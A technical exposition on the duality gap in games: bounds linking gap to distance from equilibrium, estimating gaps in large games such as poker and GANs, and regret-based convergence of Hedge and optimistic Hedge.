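Optimisers call this kind of bound gradient domination. It holds for any number of players and does not involve the diameter, so the strategy sets may be unbounded. In the game with two firms, each firm's profit has second derivative −2 in its own quantity, so μ = 2. When both firms bring 3 units, each firm's gradient is 12 − 2 · 3 − 3 = 3. The bound is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5, which is exactly the gap.

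### From a small gap to a small distance

In any single game with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets, a profile's distance to the nearest equilibrium must go to zero if its gap does. Otherwise there would be a sequence of profiles whose gaps tend to zero while they all stay at least some fixed distance from every equilibrium. Some subsequence would converge, and by continuity its limit would have a gap of zero. The limit would then be an equilibrium, which contradicts the fixed distance. This argument is enough for many convergence proofs, but it doesn't show how small the gap must be to guarantee that the profile is within, say, 0.01 of an equilibrium.

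Strong curvature provides a number. Let U be a zero-sum payoff that is μ-strongly concave in x and μ-strongly convex in y, with saddle point (x*, y*). Then

V(x, y) ≥ (μ/2)(‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖²) = (μ/2) · dist(z)².

To prove this, use the equilibrium strategies as the deviations:

1. The gap is a maximum over deviations, so V(x, y) ≥ U(x*, y) − U(x, y*).
2. The function U(x*, ·) is μ-strongly convex and y* minimises it, so U(x*, y) ≥ U(x*, y*) + (μ/2)‖y − y*‖².
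3. In the same way, U(x, y*) ≤ U(x*, y*) − (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².
4. Subtracting the third line from the second cancels U(x*, y*) and leaves the claim.

The distance is therefore at most √(2V/μ). Because of the square root, making this bound 10 times smaller requires a gap 100 times smaller. If μ = 0.02, a gap of 0.0001 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.1, and guaranteeing 0.01 requires a gap of 0.000001. The bound is exact for U(x, y) = (μ/2)(y² − x²), but interaction between the players can make it loose. Adding xy to that payoff, with both players free to choose any number, gives a gap of (μ/2)(1 + 1/μ²) · dist(z)², which for μ = 0.1 is 101 times the lower bound of (μ/2) · dist(z)².

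*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair of bounds for games in which the players choose probability distributions and the payoff includes an entropy term that rewards spreading out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between a player's distribution and the best response replaces the player's gain. The log-Sobolev inequality bounds this divergence from above by a squared gradient, and Talagrand's inequality bounds it from below by a squared distance between the distributions.

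The lower bound depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose two people each choose a number in [−1, 1] and want to match 0.99 times the other's number, so that u_1 = −(x − 0.99y)²/2 and u_2 = −(y − 0.99x)²/2. Both payoffs are strongly concave in the player's own number with μ = 1, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). At (1, 1) each player could gain 0.00005, so the gap is 0.0001, but the point is √2 away from equilibrium. Under the zero-sum bound, the gap would be at least 1.

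In general-sum games one needs a condition on all the gradients together. The game is λ-strongly monotone if

(F(z) − F(z')) · (z − z') ≤ −λ‖z − z'‖²

for all profiles z and z'. Suppose also that the gradient of each payoff in the player's own strategy is β-Lipschitz in that strategy. Then let all players consider moving a fraction s of the way from z to z*. Strong monotonicity, together with the equilibrium conditions at z*, makes F(z) · (z* − z) at least λ · dist(z)², so the players' separate gains add up to at least (sλ − s²β/2) · dist(z)². Choosing s = λ/β gives

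V(z) ≥ λ²/(2β) · dist(z)².

In the matching game λ = 0.01 and β = 1. At (1, 1) this lower bound equals 0.0001, exactly the gap.

### Matrix games

The payoff of a matrix game has no curvature, yet the gap grows at least in proportion to the distance, not to its square. The reason lies in the shape of the gap, which is the largest of finitely many linear functions, one for each pair of pure strategies:

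V(x, y) = max over i, j of [(Ry)_i − (Rᵀx)_j].

Such a function is convex and piecewise linear, like |x| + |y|, whose graph is an upside-down pyramid. Let z be a profile that is not an equilibrium, and consider the straight line to z from the nearest equilibrium z*.

1. The gap starts at 0 and becomes positive at once. If it were still 0 at some later point on the line, that point would be an equilibrium closer to z than z* is.
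2. The gap is linear for a short initial stretch, so it must start with a positive slope. (A curved function such as t² can leave zero with slope 0.)
3. By convexity, the slope never decreases along the line, so V(z) is at least the initial slope times dist(z).
4. The initial slope depends on z* and on the direction of the walk. But the set of equilibria is a polytope with finitely many faces, and the same linear pieces meet at every point in the interior of a given face. For each face the possible directions form a closed set, so there is a smallest slope, and it is positive. Let c be the smallest of these finitely many slopes.

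Hence V(z) ≥ c · dist(z) for every profile z, where the constant c > 0 depends on the game. For U(x, y) = xy on the square, which has the same kind of gap, c = 1. For rock-paper-scissors, c = 1/√2, so if the gap is 0.01, the players are within 0.015 of the even mix.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, call this inequality an error bound and trace it to Tseng (1995). Proofs that certain algorithms approach equilibrium at a geometric rate rely mainly on this bound. In *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games* (2008), for example, the number of steps is proportional to a condition measure of the payoff matrix, which plays the role of 1/c.

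Combining the error bound with V ≤ D · r gives r(z) ≥ (c/D) · dist(z), so the residual also bounds the distance. Wei and colleagues base their analysis on an inequality of this kind, which they call saddle-point metric subregularity. They prove that it holds when payoffs are linear in each player's strategy and the strategy sets are polytopes. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) notes that this result covers extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence, as in poker.

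The bound can fail when a strategy set has curved sides, even if the payoff is linear. Let x be a point in the unit disc and let the payoff be its first coordinate, whatever y is. The best choice is (1, 0). At the point on the circle at angle θ, the gap is 1 − cos θ and the squared distance to (1, 0) is 2(1 − cos θ). The gap is half the squared distance, so no positive c makes the gap at least c times the distance at every point.

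### How small the constant can be

Suppose the row player has three rows that pay δ, 0 and −1 against every column, where δ is tiny. The row player's only equilibrium strategy is the first row, and the column player's choice doesn't matter. If the row player uses the second row, the gap is δ, but the distance to equilibrium is √2, the largest possible between two mixed strategies. The constant c is therefore at most δ/√2.

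The third row keeps the payoffs on a normal scale. Without it, the payoffs would range only from 0 to δ, and rescaling them to range from 0 to 1 would raise the second row's gap to 1. With the third row, rescaling hardly changes the gap.

For most purposes the second row is a good strategy, since the player loses only δ by using it. Its distance from equilibrium matters when one wants to predict which strategies people will use, or to report the equilibrium itself. A gap of 0.000001 alone does not imply that the computed strategy is anywhere near the equilibrium strategy.

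The problem isn't limited to rows that are almost equally good. Anagnostides and Sandholm give a game in which both players choose a number from 1 to 3. The row player pays the column player γ, 2γ or 1 if both choose 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 2 : 1 : 2γ. If the row player always chooses 1 and the column player always chooses 3, the gap is γ. But when γ is small, the column player almost never chooses 3 in equilibrium, so this profile is at a distance of about 4/3 from equilibrium.

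They also prove a lower bound on the constant, for games with a unique equilibrium and no ties among the conditions that determine it. It involves three quantities:

- the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium strategies;
- the smallest loss from using a pure strategy that the equilibrium excludes;
- how far the linear equations for the equilibrium probabilities are from being redundant.

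If none of these three quantities is close to zero, the constant isn't either. In the δ example the second quantity is tiny, and in the game with γ the first and third are both of order γ.

Such games may be rare. Anagnostides and Sandholm take any n × m matrix with entries between −1 and 1 and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. With high probability, the constant of the noisy game is at least some polynomial in σ and 1/(nm). The distance from any profile with gap ε to the noisy game's equilibrium is then at most ε times a polynomial in n, m and 1/σ.

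The result applies to the noisy game, whose equilibrium may be far from that of the original. If δ = 0.000001 in the three-row example and σ = 0.01, the noise determines whether the first or the second row is best. Real games also don't always have payoffs that look independently perturbed. In poker, for example, many entries of the payoff matrix depend on the same few rules. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave sequential games to future work.

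### Three or more players

In general-sum games the gap need not be convex, and the argument for matrix games fails. For two-player games, however, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, prove that for every game and every target distance, there is an ε such that all ε-equilibria lie within the target distance of an exact equilibrium. They also prove that the number of digits needed to write ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in the target. This ε may be tiny, as in the δ example, but a computer can work with it.

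With more players even that fails. Etessami and Yannakakis construct a four-player game as follows:

1. Start with 1/2 and square it m times, which gives t = 1/2^(2^m).
2. Build a three-player game that carries out this calculation. A player's payoff can depend on whether two others both choose certain strategies, which happens with a probability equal to the product of two probabilities, so equilibrium play can multiply numbers. In the only equilibrium, player 1 uses two particular pure strategies, A and B, with probabilities t/K and 2t/K, where K is a scale factor.
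3. Add a fourth player who chooses A or B, earns 1 for matching player 1 and 0 otherwise, and has no effect on the others' payoffs.

The fourth player earns t/K on average from A and 2t/K from B, so in equilibrium this player always chooses B. If we change only that choice to A, the other three still have nothing to gain, so the gap is t/K, but the fourth player's probability of choosing A has gone from 0 to 1. With ten squarings t is below 10⁻³⁰⁸, and each further squaring doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point. This works like the δ example, except that the players' probabilities produce δ, which appears nowhere in the payoff table. A similar construction with three players gives a difference in probability of almost 1.

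With the same device, Etessami and Yannakakis show that approximating the probabilities in an equilibrium can be at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. That problem asks whether √d_1 + ... + √d_m is at most k, where d_1, ..., d_m and k are whole numbers. The two sides may agree to many digits, and when they wrote, it had been open since the 1970s whether the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. They build a game in which, in equilibrium, player 1 plays A and B with probabilities proportional to the sum and to k. The fourth player chooses A with probability 1 if the sum is larger, and with probability 0 if k is larger. (Exact ties are easy to detect beforehand.) Approximating the fourth player's probability with an error below 1/2 would therefore solve the square-root sum problem. The result also holds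 for three-player games, and for games known to have exactly one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose among several.

Finding a profile with a small gap is hard too. The problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of related problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But anyone can check a proposed answer by computing each player's best response and adding up the gains. No such check is known for the claim that a profile lies near an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players. Etessami and Yannakakis warn that treating the two tasks as one could lead to false conclusions, such as that the square-root sum problem is in NP.

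## Estimating the gap in games too large for exact best responses

Computing the gap requires finding a best response for every player. In a matrix game, each one takes a single matrix-vector product. In a sequential game such as poker, a pure strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might face, so a player with 100 situations and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, about 10³⁰. Researchers also want to track the gap during training, for several algorithms and many random seeds, which multiplies the computation.

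Depending on the size of the game, researchers compute best responses exactly, train approximate ones, or estimate payoffs from samples. Approximate best responses make the gap look too small, while noise in sampled payoffs tends to make it look too large.

### Exact best responses

An information state is everything a player knows at some point in the game, such as their own cards and the bets so far. It usually covers many positions, which differ in what the player cannot see. An exact best response takes three steps:

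1. Fix the other players' strategies. For each position, multiply the probabilities of the chance events and opponents' actions that lead to it.
2. Start from the end of the game and work backwards. At each information state, average the payoff of each action over the positions it covers, with the products from step 1 as weights.
3. Choose the action with the highest average, and use its value in the calculations for earlier states.

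Suppose a player holds a king, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. The opponent always bets with the ace and bets half the time with the queen, so after a bet the ace is twice as likely as the queen. If calling wins 3 against the queen and loses 1 against the ace, it earns (1/3) · 3 − (2/3) · 1 = 1/3 on average. Folding earns 0, so the best response is to call. A search that treated the two positions separately would call only against the queen and compute an average of 1, but no player could do that without seeing the opponent's card.

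Computing an exact best response takes longer as the number of positions grows. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that it takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards and two betting rounds. The calculation is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible in the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

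Many papers therefore report gaps only for games like Leduc. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) consider this a poor test in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, because success in Leduc means learning precise probabilities for a few recurring information states, while a player in a large game needs good strategies for states it has never visited. They wrote code that computes the gap exactly for five games with 6 to 27 million information states: a version of liar's dice, and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The code saves memory by computing payoffs as needed instead of storing the whole payoff matrix, and one evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

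### Trained best responses

Once we fix the opponent's strategy, finding a best response is a single-player problem that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Timbers and colleagues combine tree search with a neural network that they train to exploit the fixed opponent. Like any single deviation, the trained strategy gives only a lower bound on the gap.

The bound can be close to the true gap. In Leduc poker, the gap of two players who choose actions at random is 4.74, and the neural-network version gave a bound of 4.07, or 86% of that. It took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation, so the method makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible.

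Timbers and colleagues also tested three simple strategies in a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options, where they could work out the gap analytically. They compared their method with local best response, a method from poker research that looks only a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will call from then on. The gaps are in big blinds per game:

| Strategy | Exact gap | Trained best response | Local best response |
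|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random actions | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response does well against the player who always calls because its assumption is correct there. Lower bounds can rank two profiles in the wrong order because the shortfall depends on the strategy. With the trained best response, the always-call profile would look better than a profile whose entire gap of 1.8 the method found.

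Failure to find a profitable deviation is weak evidence that none exists. In chess, the method learned to beat an early version of an agent modelled on AlphaZero, but not versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their exploiter, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat a much stronger agent. It steered the game to a final board that the agent misjudged under the computer's scoring rules, although human players would have scored it as a win for the agent. The exploiter took longer to find this strategy when the agent searched more before each move.

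One proposal is to use the difficulty of finding an exploit as a separate measure of strength. A chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, but the first is obviously the better player.

### Payoffs estimated from samples

When payoffs are estimated from sampled games, taking the maximum favours strategies whose payoffs were overestimated. Let û(w) be an estimate of the payoff u(w) that is correct on average, and let w* be the true best response. The largest estimate is always at least û(w*), so on average it is at least u(w*), the true best-response payoff. It is too high on average unless w* always has the largest estimate.

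Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors mix evenly, so the gap is 0. To estimate it, we let the row player try each move in one game against the even mix. Each result is −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3. The best of the three results is 1 with probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27 and −1 with probability 1/27, so it averages 18/27 = 2/3. Doing the same for the column player gives an average estimated gap of 4/3. With more games per move, the error falls slowly:

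| Games per move | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated gap | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Averaging many estimates that each use 100 games per move does not reduce the bias, because their average tends to 0.14. The bias shrinks only with more games per move, and making it 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many. It is most troublesome near an equilibrium, where all the pure strategies that a player mixes have the same payoff, so which one looks best depends only on noise.

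The usual remedy is to choose the best response with one set of games and measure its payoff with another. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the column player mixes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so that a row player who mixes evenly could gain 0.25 by switching to paper. If we try each move once, the best result averages 0.69, which overestimates the gain. If we instead take the move with the best result, breaking ties at random, and play it again in new games, it earns 0.06 on average, because one trial per move often picks the wrong move. This second estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the gain, as it is for any imperfect best response.

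The same bias affects learning rules that use noisy gains. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, study a rule that shifts probability towards actions with positive gains and treats negative gains as zero, which makes noisy gains too large on average. They prove that the resulting bias in the update is at most (m − 1)σ, where m is the number of actions and σ bounds the standard deviation of the noise.

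### Comparing learning algorithms by their gaps

Rudolph and colleagues used their code for exact calculation to test the common belief that general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a strategy directly towards higher payoffs, fail in games with hidden information. They compared three such methods with four designed for games, including methods derived from fictitious play and from counterfactual regret minimisation, which minimises regret separately at each information state.

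Each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm was tested with 50 settings and three random seeds per setting. The best five settings were then run again with ten new seeds, for about 7,000 runs in total. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings may have been lucky, which makes its gap look too small. The specialised algorithms did not outperform the general ones, and most did clearly worse. But four of the five games are similar, and the result depends on the settings tried and on a limit of 10 million training steps.

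In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) asked whether algorithms need fewer real games to learn if they also practise in a learned model of the game. They added such a model to regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD), which penalises players for straying from a periodically updated reference strategy, and to magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which uses a fixed reference strategy.

The gap was computed exactly in Leduc poker and two other games. In phantom tic-tac-toe, RNaD with the model needed about a quarter as many real games to reach the same gap as without it. In Leduc, the model with its default settings made RNaD worse because it did not learn to tell the possible deals of private cards apart.

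Two larger games, 13-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Battleship on a 5 × 5 board, required trained best responses. For each frozen strategy profile and each player, Holeček and Lisý trained ten best responses for 3,000 steps, tested each in 100,000 games, kept the best result and added up the two players' results. With five algorithms, ten training runs and three checkpoints, that makes 3,000 best responses per game. The gaps they found at the end of training were:

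| Algorithm | Goofspiel | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| RNaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| RNaD with model | 0.168 | 1.169 |
| MMD | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| MMD with model | 0.763 | 0.817 |

The model helped RNaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but it did not help RNaD in Battleship or MMD in Goofspiel. Results also varied widely between training runs. For RNaD in Goofspiel, two standard deviations were 0.29 without the model and 0.14 with it.

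These numbers also depend on the search. Averaging the ten best responses instead of keeping the best one lowers the 0.168 to 0.093, and in two of the ten training runs the average best response did worse than the strategy it was supposed to improve on. Keeping the best of ten noisy results also introduces the upward bias described above, but with 100,000 games and payoffs between −1 and 1, this bias is at most about 0.005 per player.

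The versions of RNaD with and without the model won equally often when they played each other at Goofspiel, although one had less than half the other's estimated gap. Holeček and Lisý trust the gap more than the match results, since a match only measures strength against one opponent.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to imitate data such as photographs through a zero-sum game between two neural networks, in which a generator produces fake examples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each network's loss depends on how good the other is, so it is hard to judge progress from the loss curves. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the duality gap instead. Their method copies both networks, trains each copy for a fixed number of steps against the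 frozen original of its opponent, and subtracts the two resulting payoffs. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the payoffs, which avoids the bias from reusing samples.

They also prove that, if the networks can represent any function, the gap is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated data, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The best discriminator against a given generator earns this divergence minus log 2. A generator that reproduces the real data perfectly holds any discriminator to at most −log 2. The gap is at least the difference between these two payoffs, and so at least the divergence. This bound applies to the true gap, and an estimate from a few steps of training may be much smaller.

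On a standard set of small images, the estimated gap ranked four kinds of GAN in the same order as the Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of image quality that requires a pretrained image classifier. But for one of the four, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.32. For that GAN, the first term of the gap, the payoff of the best discriminator, had a correlation of 0.88 with the Fréchet inception distance. This term depends only on the generator, so a poor discriminator cannot distort it.

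Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, pointed out that the estimate can be zero far from equilibrium. The copies start from the current networks and follow gradients, so they do not move if both gradients are zero. In the game U(x, y) = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], both gradients are zero at (0, 0), so the estimated gap is 0 although the true gap is 1. They propose shifting the copies slightly before training them. Starting from x = 0.1, the maximiser's copy climbs to x = 1, and the estimated gap becomes 1.

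Another difficulty is that a good GAN may not be at an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, showed that some GAN games have no equilibrium, not even a local one. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN until it produced realistic images, then continued training only the generator. The generator's loss fell, so the GAN had not been at an equilibrium, but the images got worse.

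They therefore proposed a proximal duality gap, which lets the discriminator respond to the generator's deviation, with a penalty of λ times the squared size of its adjustment. It replaces U(x, y') in the second term of the duality gap V(x, y) with the maximum over x' of U(x', y') − λ‖x' − x‖². A very large λ gives back the ordinary gap. With λ = 0, the proximal gap of U(x, y) = (x − y)² is (1 + |y|)² − 1, which is zero at y = 0, the minimiser's best choice when moving first.

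Training language models on people's preferences between answers can also be treated as a game. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, mention it as a case where averaging strategies takes a lot of computing resources, but their experiments use convex-concave games. Their "gap function" is the maximum over w of F(z) · (w − z). This is the gradient bound on V(z) from the previous section, and it can be much larger than V(z). In the game with two firms, the bound is 18 when both firms bring 3 units, while V = 4.5.

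### Checking a reported gap

Before comparing a reported gap with another one, it is worth asking four questions:

- Who computed the best response? An exact algorithm gives the gap itself. A trained or heuristic best response gives a lower bound, and how tight the bound is may differ between the profiles being compared.
- With what budget? Lower bounds are comparable only if the searches had the same budget. A best response that earns less than the current strategy shows that the budget was too small. For sampled payoffs, check how many games lie behind each estimate and whether new games were used to measure the chosen response.
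- In what payoff units? Holeček and Lisý divide payoffs in Leduc poker by 13, the largest bet. On that scale, the random players' gap of 4.74 becomes 0.36.
- Divided by what? Rudolph and colleagues and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide by the number of players, which would turn 4.74 into 2.37. Holeček and Lisý do not, and neither do Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, who study games with more than two players.

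## Convergence of average play from regret bounds

When two learning algorithms play a convex-concave game against each other, we can bound the gap of their average strategies using only a bound on each player's regret, without computing a best response.

Let (x_t, y_t) be the strategies in round t, and write avg for the average over the rounds t = 1, ..., T. The players' regrets R_x and R_y, meaning their total shortfalls against the best single fixed strategy, then satisfy

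R_x/T = max over x' of avg U(x', y_t) − avg U(x_t, y_t),
R_y/T = avg U(x_t, y_t) − min over y' of avg U(x_t, y').

If x̄ and ȳ are the players' average strategies, then

V(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (R_x + R_y)/T.

### The proof

1. Add the two lines. The maximiser earned exactly what the minimiser lost, so avg U(x_t, y_t) cancels. This step uses the zero-sum property. It leaves (R_x + R_y)/T = max over x' of avg U(x', y_t) − min over y' of avg U(x_t, y').
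2. U is convex in y, so U(x', ȳ) ≤ avg U(x', y_t) for every x'. The first term is therefore at least max over x' of U(x', ȳ).
3. U is concave in x, so U(x̄, y') ≥ avg U(x_t, y') for every y'. The second term is therefore at most min over y' of U(x̄, y').
4. The difference is at least max over x' of U(x', ȳ) − min over y' of U(x̄, y'), which is V(x̄, ȳ).

Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, credits the result for matrix games to Freund and Schapire (1999). In a matrix game U is linear in each strategy, so steps 2 and 3 hold with equality and the gap is exactly (R_x + R_y)/T, as Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) note in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*. One player's regret may be negative, but R_x + R_y cannot be negative because the gap is always at least zero.

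Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, so that every round is a tie. After every third round, any fixed strategy would also have averaged 0, so both regrets are 0. The average strategies are then the even mix, and their gap is 0. But in every round each player could have gained 1 by switching, so the gap of the strategies they played is always 2. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* that the sum of the gaps in individual rounds is at least each player's regret, but can be far larger.

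The bound can fail without the curvature conditions. In the game U(x, y) = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], let the minimiser always play y = 0 while the maximiser alternates between x = 1 and x = −1. The payoff is 1 in every round. After an even number of rounds, neither player could have done better by playing one fixed number throughout, so both regrets are 0. However, the average strategies are (0, 0), where the gap is 1. Step 3 fails because it needs U to be concave in x, and this U is convex in x. If we treat the maximiser's moves as a mixed strategy that chooses 1 and −1 with probability 1/2 each, the inequality holds again, because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities.

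The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) also uses the inequality to prove the minimax theorem. The gap of any pair of strategies is at least min max U − max min U. If both players use algorithms whose average regret tends to zero, the inequality bounds this difference above by a quantity that tends to zero, so the difference must be zero.

### Multiplicative weights

To get a number out of the inequality, we need an algorithm with a regret bound that holds against any opponent. The standard choice for matrix games is the multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge. A player with n actions and a learning rate η > 0 proceeds as follows:

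1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. Observe the payoff g_t(i) that each action i would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy.
4. Multiply the weight of each action i by exp(η g_t(i)), and return to step 2.

The player doesn't need to know the payoff matrix or how many actions the opponent has.

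To bound the regret for payoffs in [−1, 1], follow the sum of the weights, which starts at n. By Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about bounded random variables, a round in which the player earns p on average multiplies the sum by at most exp(ηp + η²/2). After T rounds the sum is therefore at most n · exp(η · (total earned) + η²T/2). It is also at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(η · (total that action would have earned)). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

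regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

Setting η = √(2 ln n / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most √(2T ln n). *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) states the bound for losses between 0 and 1, where it is half as large because the range is half as wide.

If both players have n actions and use this algorithm, then

V(x̄, ȳ) ≤ 2√(2 ln n / T).

For rock-paper-scissors and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the gap of the averages is at most 0.03. By the earlier error bound with c = 1/√2, the averages are within 0.042 of the even mix. With 1,000 actions instead of 3, the bound on the gap rises only to 0.074, since it depends on n only through its logarithm. Making the bound 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

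The best learning rate depends on T. With a fixed rate η, the bound on the gap is 2(ln n)/(ηT) + η, which approaches η rather than zero as T grows. Players who don't know T in advance can restart the algorithm with a smaller rate each time the number of rounds doubles, which makes the constant in the bound somewhat larger.

If the minimiser sees x_t before choosing a best response y_t, the minimiser's regret is at most zero, so only the maximiser's regret counts, which halves the bound. Fictitious play has no such regret bound, because its players respond to the opponent's past average and can have regret proportional to T.

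### Optimistic updates

Against an opponent who may do anything, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √T. A learning opponent is more predictable, however, because such an opponent changes strategy gradually. Optimistic algorithms use this by treating the last payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. In optimistic Hedge, the weight of action i in round t is

exp(η · [g_1(i) + ... + g_{t−1}(i) + g_{t−1}(i)]),

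so the latest payoff counts twice. According to *Online Learning*, Popov had proposed a procedure of this kind for saddle-point problems in 1980, long before researchers in online learning arrived at it.

The proof that this helps starts from a sharper regret bound. Let the maximiser have m actions and the minimiser n, with payoffs in [−1, 1]. Let a_t be the total change in the maximiser's probabilities between rounds t − 1 and t, b_t the same for the minimiser, and δ_t the largest error in the maximiser's forecast of any action's payoff. A special case of Tsuchiya's bound is

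R_x ≤ (ln m)/η + η · (sum of δ_t²) − (1/(4η)) · (sum of a_t²).

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, call this type of bound "regret bounded by variation in utilities". The middle term is small if the forecasts are good, and the last term lowers the bound when the player's own strategy moves a lot. The rest takes three steps:

1. The forecast error comes from the change in the minimiser's strategy, so δ_t ≤ b_t from the second round on. In the first round the forecast is 0 and δ_1 ≤ 1.
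2. The same holds for the minimiser with the roles reversed, so each player's movement raises the bound on the other's regret and lowers the bound on their own.
3. Add the two bounds. The squared movements of both players now have the coefficient η − 1/(4η), which is zero at η = 1/2. What remains is R_x + R_y ≤ 2 ln m + 2 ln n + 1.

The sum of the regrets stays below a constant for any number of rounds T, so the gap of the averages is at most (2 ln(mn) + 1)/T. For rock-paper-scissors and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.00054, about 55 times smaller than the bound for ordinary multiplicative weights. The bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 after 540 rounds of the optimistic version and about 88,000 rounds of the ordinary version.

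Tsuchiya shows that this analysis cannot be improved for optimistic Hedge at this learning rate. The proof uses a game in which one action is better than all the others by Δ, whatever the opponent does. A player who starts with m equally likely actions needs roughly (ln m)/(ηΔ) rounds to settle on the best one and loses up to Δ in each round, so the regret approaches (ln m)/η. If the players know how many actions their opponent has, they can choose better learning rates. When one player has 2 actions and the other has a million, this lowers the bound on the sum of the regrets from 30 to 14.4.

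The argument extends to convex-concave games with smooth payoffs, meaning that the players' gradients change at most in proportion to changes in their strategies. *Online Learning* proves the 1/T rate for such games. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves it for the two methods in its title, with the gap restricted to a bounded set.

A better guarantee doesn't always mean a smaller gap in practice. Farina and colleagues compared optimistic methods with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation whose guarantee is only of order 1/√T. In a small matrix game, the gap shrank like T^(−0.74) under CFR+ and faster than 1/T under the optimistic methods. The optimistic methods also did well in three-card Kuhn poker, but CFR+ was faster in games with deeper trees.

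### General-sum games and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose the two friends choosing between cafés meet at the first café in odd rounds and at the second in even rounds. Each earns 1.5 per round on average. Always going to the first café would have earned 1 and always going to the second 0.5, so each friend's regret per round is −0.5. If the inequality held here, the gap of the averages would be at most −1, but the gap is never negative. Each friend's average strategy is to choose either café with probability 1/2. If both friends play this strategy independently, each expects to earn 0.75, while either could earn 1 by switching to the first café, so the gap is 0.5.

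The proof breaks at step 1, because the current payoffs no longer cancel. For a two-player game with any payoff matrices, write S for the two players' total payoff. Then

V(x̄, ȳ) = (R_x + R_y)/T + avg S(x_t, y_t) − S(x̄, ȳ).

In the example this is −1 + 3 − 1.5 = 0.5. The friends earn 3 together when they coordinate, but only 1.5 if each randomises separately. In a zero-sum game both totals are zero.

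In every game, low regret still guarantees an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint choices such that no player can earn more on average by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw while the others follow the draw. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on one another. Picking one of the T rounds at random and playing that round's strategies gives such a distribution, up to an error equal to the largest regret divided by T. The friends' alternation is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

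Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms reach these equilibria faster than the usual 1/√T rate, with each player's average regret falling as T^(−3/4) in games with any number of players. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a family of optimistic methods either comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium or ends up with a negative sum of regrets, as the friends do, that is below −CT for some C > 0. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) cites a general-sum game with three actions per player in which multiplicative weights fails to converge even on average.

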